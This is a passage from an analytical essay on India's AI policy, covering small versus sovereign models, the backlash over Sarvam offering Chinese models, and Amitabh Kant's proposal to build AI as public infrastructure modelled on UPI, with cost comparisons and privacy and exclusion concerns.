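A third group wants India to build models but keep them small. Bal says India needs useful models, not simply larger ones. BharatGen has adapted its 2.9-billion-parameter model for farming, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. In November, Sarvam released an open-weight model that makes simple business decisions in 44 milliseconds, according to webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026). A company that only needs to sort a million customer complaints can use a model without broader abilities.

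Srinivasan says much of the near-term value for India lies in older predictive methods for tasks such as forecasting demand or spotting a machine that is about to fail. He combines these with small open models adapted to India, but he still wants the country to have at least two credible sovereign models by 2030.

Small models are cheap, and an organisation can run them on its own computers, but they work less well on tasks they weren't built for. A model that reads land records, for example, may be of no use to a citizen who wants to know how to appeal against a mistake in them. Someone then has to connect it to a general model, which could again be foreign.

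#### The argument over Sarvam's Chinese models

These disagreements became public in November 2026, when Sarvam opened Token Factory, whose global models come from Google and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. The launch drew an online backlash because Sarvam had become the best-known company in India's push for AI independence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). Investors had valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion in April.

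Critics asked why a company that had received public support to build Indian models was now selling Chinese ones. Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar replied that the service runs on GPUs the company had obtained privately, and that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country. The government accepted this, saying that its support was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam had not misused it, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

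The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese models run in India, out of Beijing's reach, and the revenue may help pay for Sarvam's next model. But the product range suggests that Indian models still can't meet every need. If Sarvam 105B were good enough for all its customers, the company would have much less reason to offer them four foreign alternatives.

In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame government policy more than Sarvam. They argue that India supports a few chosen companies without building the wider industry they need, including firms that run models and build products on them. Cheap GPUs lower a developer's costs but don't bring in customers. A ministry that bought Indian speech or document models for its own offices might help as much as another round of subsidies, if it first tested them against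 foreign ones.

### Kant's position in July 2026

Kant took up the question again at a public event in July 2026. According to Open Magazine, he said India doesn't have to produce the world's biggest language model and should try to use AI better than any other country in health care, education, manufacturing and cities. "You can't be a champion of everything," he said, adding that he wanted India to be "a champion of some nodes" in the global supply chain. He listed India's strengths as its AI talent, abundant data, public policy and data centres powered by renewable energy.

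This is compatible with his call in February for models built by India or the Global South, because his quoted words didn't mention size. It would be a retreat from the call as some headlines from the summit presented it. A country can have its own models without having the biggest ones, as India does with Sarvam 105B.

Kant's two positions are still in some tension. If Indians become the world's best users of AI but mostly use American models, they will send American companies even more data and depend on them more, which is what he warned about in February. His two aims are compatible only if much of that use runs on models India controls, whether Indian engineers trained or downloaded them. Kant's emphasis has moved closer to Nilekani's, but he hasn't said how much of India's AI should run on Indian models or which uses should come first.

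Much of India's "abundant data" is private or unlabelled, and developers can't train on it until someone collects it lawfully, removes personal details and puts it in a suitable form.

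## AI as public infrastructure

At the same session in New Delhi, Kant proposed that India build a shared public layer for AI and let private firms compete on top of it, as they do in digital payments. This approach suits datasets, speech recordings and translation, some of which India has already built. It is less suited to language models and would not keep American companies out.

Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems on which public bodies and private firms build services. Kant credited India's success with such systems to open-source software, open APIs and systems that work together across borders. Business Today and Deccan Herald's *AI should follow blueprint of India's DPI* both quote him as then saying that there has to be a "digital public identity in AI".

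Kant almost certainly meant "infrastructure". Nothing else in his reported remarks is about identifying people. In his post on X, quoted in The Statesman, he wrote that AI must be "designed and governed as public infrastructure" and called for "open, interoperable rails". The Tribune also understood him this way in *Kant pitches AI as India's next leap in public infrastructure*. Outlook Business reported that he wanted a "phygital" layer, which usually means a digital service combined with physical help, such as a clerk at a counter.

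### One payment on UPI

Kant's model for AI as public infrastructure is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a shared payment system that began in 2016. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit backed by the central bank and commercial banks, runs it. UPI lets a customer in Pune use the app PhonePe to buy ₹300 of vegetables from a grocer who has a different bank.

1. The customer scans the grocer's QR code, which contains a payment address rather like an email address.
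2. The customer enters the amount and a PIN. PhonePe sends the instruction to NPCI through a partner bank, because only regulated banks can move money on UPI.
3. NPCI passes the request to the customer's bank, which checks the PIN and the balance and takes ₹300 from the account.
4. NPCI tells the grocer's bank to add ₹300, and both people see a confirmation within seconds.
5. The two banks settle what they owe each other through the central bank.

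A UPI customer can switch apps without changing banks. Before UPI, a transfer between banks could take two days, and one company's digital wallet couldn't pay into another's, according to *The design of digital financial infrastructure* (D'Silva, Filková and colleagues, 2019).

UPI handled 824 million payments a day in November, according to Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21% To 24.72 Billion* (2026). In *The organisation of digital payments in India*, Cornelli, Frost and colleagues (2024) attribute UPI's growth partly to the open design that Kant praised, but also to its being free for users.

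Somebody still has to pay. Mondal (2026), in *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee*, cites industry estimates of ₹20,000 crore (about $2.1 billion) a year for servers, fraud prevention and technical support. Banks and payment companies bear most of this, and a government subsidy covers about 11 per cent. The system carried 133 billion payments in the first half of 2026, according to Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). At that rate, the average cost is:

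₹200 billion ÷ 266 billion payments ≈ ₹0.75 per payment

In September 2026 NPCI announced that shops would pay a fee of 0.4 per cent on most payments above ₹2,000, capped at ₹300. The grocer would still pay nothing on a ₹300 payment. A shop that sold a ₹3,000 pair of shoes would pay ₹12. Under the split reported in The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026), the customer's bank would get ₹4.80, the payment gateway ₹3.60, the app ₹2.40 and the app's partner bank ₹1.20. NPCI's chief expected 80 per cent of the fee to come from businesses with a turnover above ₹1,000 crore, according to Rediff's *NPCI Chief Clarifies UPI Transaction Charges Impact On Consumers* (2026).

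This looks a little like what Kant fears from American companies, which is years of free service and then a charge once everyone depends on it. But Indians can influence this charge through politics. Opposition parties called it a tax, and traders complained to the finance minister. NPCI then postponed the fee from 15 October until after Diwali, citing the festive season. The fee still had no start date on 1 December, according to Punjabi Jagran's *UPI ਲੈਣ-ਦੇਣ 'ਚ ਨਵੰਬਰ ਦੌਰਾਨ 21% ਦਾ ਉਛਾਲ* (2026). Indian shopkeepers have no comparable influence over what OpenAI charges, which I think is one of the better arguments for a public layer.

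A public layer doesn't guarantee Indian ownership of the services built on it. In November 2025, Walmart-backed PhonePe handled 45.6 per cent of UPI payments and Google Pay 34.4 per cent, according to Entrackr's *PhonePe gains market share in November*. Two apps with American owners or backers therefore handled 80 per cent of the payments on India's best-known public system. The shared system limits their power because users can leave easily, but it hasn't replaced them.

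### Fifty years of progress in seven

Kant said that digital public infrastructure had let India "leapfrog 50 years of progress in seven years". That claim, which is about bank accounts, seems to come from a Bank for International Settlements paper by D'Silva and colleagues.

An estimated 27 per cent of Indian adults had an account in 2008, and 80 per cent had one by 2017. A comparison of 121 countries in 2011 found that account ownership rises with income per person. Based on that relationship and the growth forecasts of 2008, India would not have been rich enough to reach 80 per cent until 2055, so an increase that took nine years would normally have taken 47.

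Much of the credit goes to Aadhaar, India's identity system, which began in 2010. It gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their name, date of birth, gender, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. A bank can check a customer's identity against these records and get a yes or no. D'Silva and colleagues cite an estimate that electronic checks based on Aadhaar could cut the cost of verifying a new customer from $15 to about 7 cents. A bank can then afford to open an account for somebody with very little money.

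The paper calls the 47 years "one rough estimate", and the caution is justified because comparing rich and poor countries in a single year is a weak guide to how fast one country will change. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of Aadhaar from that of other policies, including a government campaign that had opened almost 380 million basic accounts by December 2019. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also cites mobile internet access and wide 4G coverage as factors. UPI can't explain much of the increase, because 53 per cent of adults already had accounts in 2014, two years before it began. Having an account also doesn't mean using it. In the World Bank's 2017 survey, nearly half of Indian account holders had made no deposit or withdrawal in the past year.

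The claim became bolder as people repeated it. Ardic Alper, Galicia Rabadan and colleagues wrote in the World Bank's *G20 Policy Recommendations for Advancing Financial Inclusion and Productivity Gains* that the change could have taken "up to 47 years" and that other policies had been critical, as quoted in The Week's *World Bank hails India's digital success story in G20 key document* (2023). Prime Minister Modi turned this into "at least 47 long years" and praised the country's "digital payment infrastructure", according to the Prime Minister's Office. Kant then rounded the figure up to 50 and applied it to progress in general. The original finding is still impressive, but it doesn't justify expecting AI to advance India by half a century.

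### What a public layer for AI would contain

Kant's reported remarks don't specify what the AI layer would include. If it followed UPI, it would provide things that many developers need but few can afford to build alone, such as datasets, speech and translation tools, and shared quality tests. It could also include cheap computing, which India already subsidises. In October 2026 the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said the government was adding 20,000 processors, which would increase its total by about half, according to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026).

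**AIKosh** is the government's repository of datasets and models. In December 2025 it held 5,722 datasets and 251 models from 54 organisations, according to the Press Information Bureau. The Prime Minister's Office gives a figure of more than 7,500 datasets, which is probably more recent. These totals are a poor guide to the amount of training data, because a small spreadsheet and a thousand hours of speech each count as one dataset. Developers may prefer to get models elsewhere, since far more of them downloaded BharatGen's Param2 from Hugging Face than from AIKosh.

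There is much better evidence that Bhashini, the government's language service, is being used. It offers more than 350 models for tasks such as translation, speech recognition and reading text aloud. Webindia123's *Data is the oil for AI models* (2026) reports that in December 2026 it was handling more than 24 million inferences, or runs of a model, a day and had handled over nine billion in all. A spoken question in Tamil might need four inferences, to turn the speech into text, translate it, translate the answer back and read it aloud. If all the traffic were like that, 24 million inferences would be six million questions a day, which is substantial for a public language service but tiny next to the number of payments UPI handles.

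Bhashini had to create much of its own data. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said many Indian languages had no digital data when the work began. Fieldworkers recorded people describing pictures and had the descriptions translated. Bhashini later asked citizens to contribute data voluntarily, and state governments now run paid and unpaid campaigns. Goa, for example, is collecting Konkani data. Unpaid contributors give their data away much as ChatGPT users do, but developers other than OpenAI can benefit from it.

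Running public services can also produce useful data that a general web crawl could not replace. The non-profit Wadhwani AI built models using Nikshay, India's tuberculosis data platform, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Open Networks, DPIs Are Key to Scaling Social Impact*.

India's system for sharing financial data suggests another piece of public AI infrastructure, the one that comes closest to addressing Kant's complaint about chats. Since 2016 the central bank has had rules for companies called account aggregators, which pass a person's financial records between institutions with the person's consent. The aggregators can't read the records, and any institution that requests data must also supply it when asked. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a user in Chennai could tell OpenAI to send their chats to Sarvam. Few people might bother, and chats often contain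 other people's secrets. But the rule would weaken OpenAI's exclusive control over what Indians type into ChatGPT, which neither AIKosh nor Bhashini does.

### Where the comparison with payments fails

#### Answers cost money to produce

The difference in average cost between a payment and a language model's answer is smaller than one might expect, even though a payment is a short message and each answer takes a great deal of computing. Suppose 500 million Indians each ask three short questions a day, and the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 for each question. The table uses the prices developers paid for GPT-5 in August 2025 and pay for Sarvam 105B now.

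| | Number per year | Average cost of each | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPI payments | 266 billion | ₹0.75 | $2.1 billion |
| Answers from Sarvam 105B | 548 billion | ₹0.03 | $160 million |
| Answers from GPT-5 | 548 billion | ₹0.65 | $3.8 billion |

Sarvam's introductory price may be below cost. Even at several times that price, the government could probably afford to offer simple answers in Indian languages to everyone. Difficult work would be harder to afford. A programming task for which GPT-5 writes 100,000 tokens costs $1, as much as about 127 UPI payments. A model's computing bill also grows with every answer, whereas one more UPI payment adds almost nothing because much of UPI's cost is for systems and staff that it needs anyway.

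The natural solution is to make the cheap parts public and charge for heavy use. Another disadvantage of a free public chatbot is that it would compete with Indian start-ups, as free foreign chatbots already do.

#### Models age quickly

UPI still works on the same principle after ten years, but a language model can fall well behind newer ones within months. A government that built its public layer around one model would have to keep replacing it.

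The best reply is to build the public layer from parts that last. A recording of Konkani made this year can help train a model in 2030, and a good set of exam questions in Marathi can test models that don't exist yet. Developers can also use a common interface to reach models, so that an old model is easier to replace.

A common interface would achieve less in AI than in payments. A payment needs both people to be on connected systems, so every bank that joined UPI made it more useful to other banks' customers. People can use different chatbots without those systems being connected. Many AI companies also already copy OpenAI's API format, which makes switching fairly easy without a public system.

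#### American companies can use open data too

If India publishes thousands of hours of speech, OpenAI and Google can train on it. They may gain the most, since they have the most computing power. Kant's support for open systems is therefore in tension with his objection to foreign companies profiting from Indian data.

But sharing the data doesn't use it up, and Indian developers would otherwise have much less of it. If ChatGPT gets better at Konkani as a result, Konkani speakers gain. For someone mainly worried about price, sharing is worthwhile because competitors can train on the same recordings, which makes it harder for any company to charge a lot for AI that speaks the language.

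India could instead attach conditions, for example by asking large companies to pay or contribute their own data, as institutions must in the financial system. These would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely prove what data a model was trained on. Heavy paperwork could also discourage small developers.

### Privacy and exclusion

D'Silva and colleagues acknowledge that Aadhaar has had data breaches, and that critics worry about how a single identification number affects privacy. If a person's bank, hospital and phone company all store the same number, someone who obtains their records can combine them into a detailed profile. Aadhaar provides some protection against this by letting people use a temporary number in place of the permanent one, and by not recording why a company asked for a check.

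A public AI service would need stronger protection, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Taken literally, Kant's "digital public identity in AI" could mean linking those conversations to a government number, which would be a very bad idea. A service can translate a sentence or answer a question about fertiliser without identifying the user.

Exclusion is a separate problem. A labourer with worn fingerprints can fail an Aadhaar check and be refused subsidised food. In a large randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that requiring fingerprint checks did not by itself reduce theft from the food programme, but cut benefits by about 10 per cent for recipients who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number.

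AI could exclude people in a similar way if a government office relied on it. A speech system trained on few recordings of Lepcha, a language of the eastern Himalayas, may misunderstand an elderly speaker applying for a pension. The error may be harder to notice than a failed fingerprint check because the system can fluently answer the wrong question. The "phygital" part of Kant's proposal matters because the applicant needs a clerk who can listen and correct the record.
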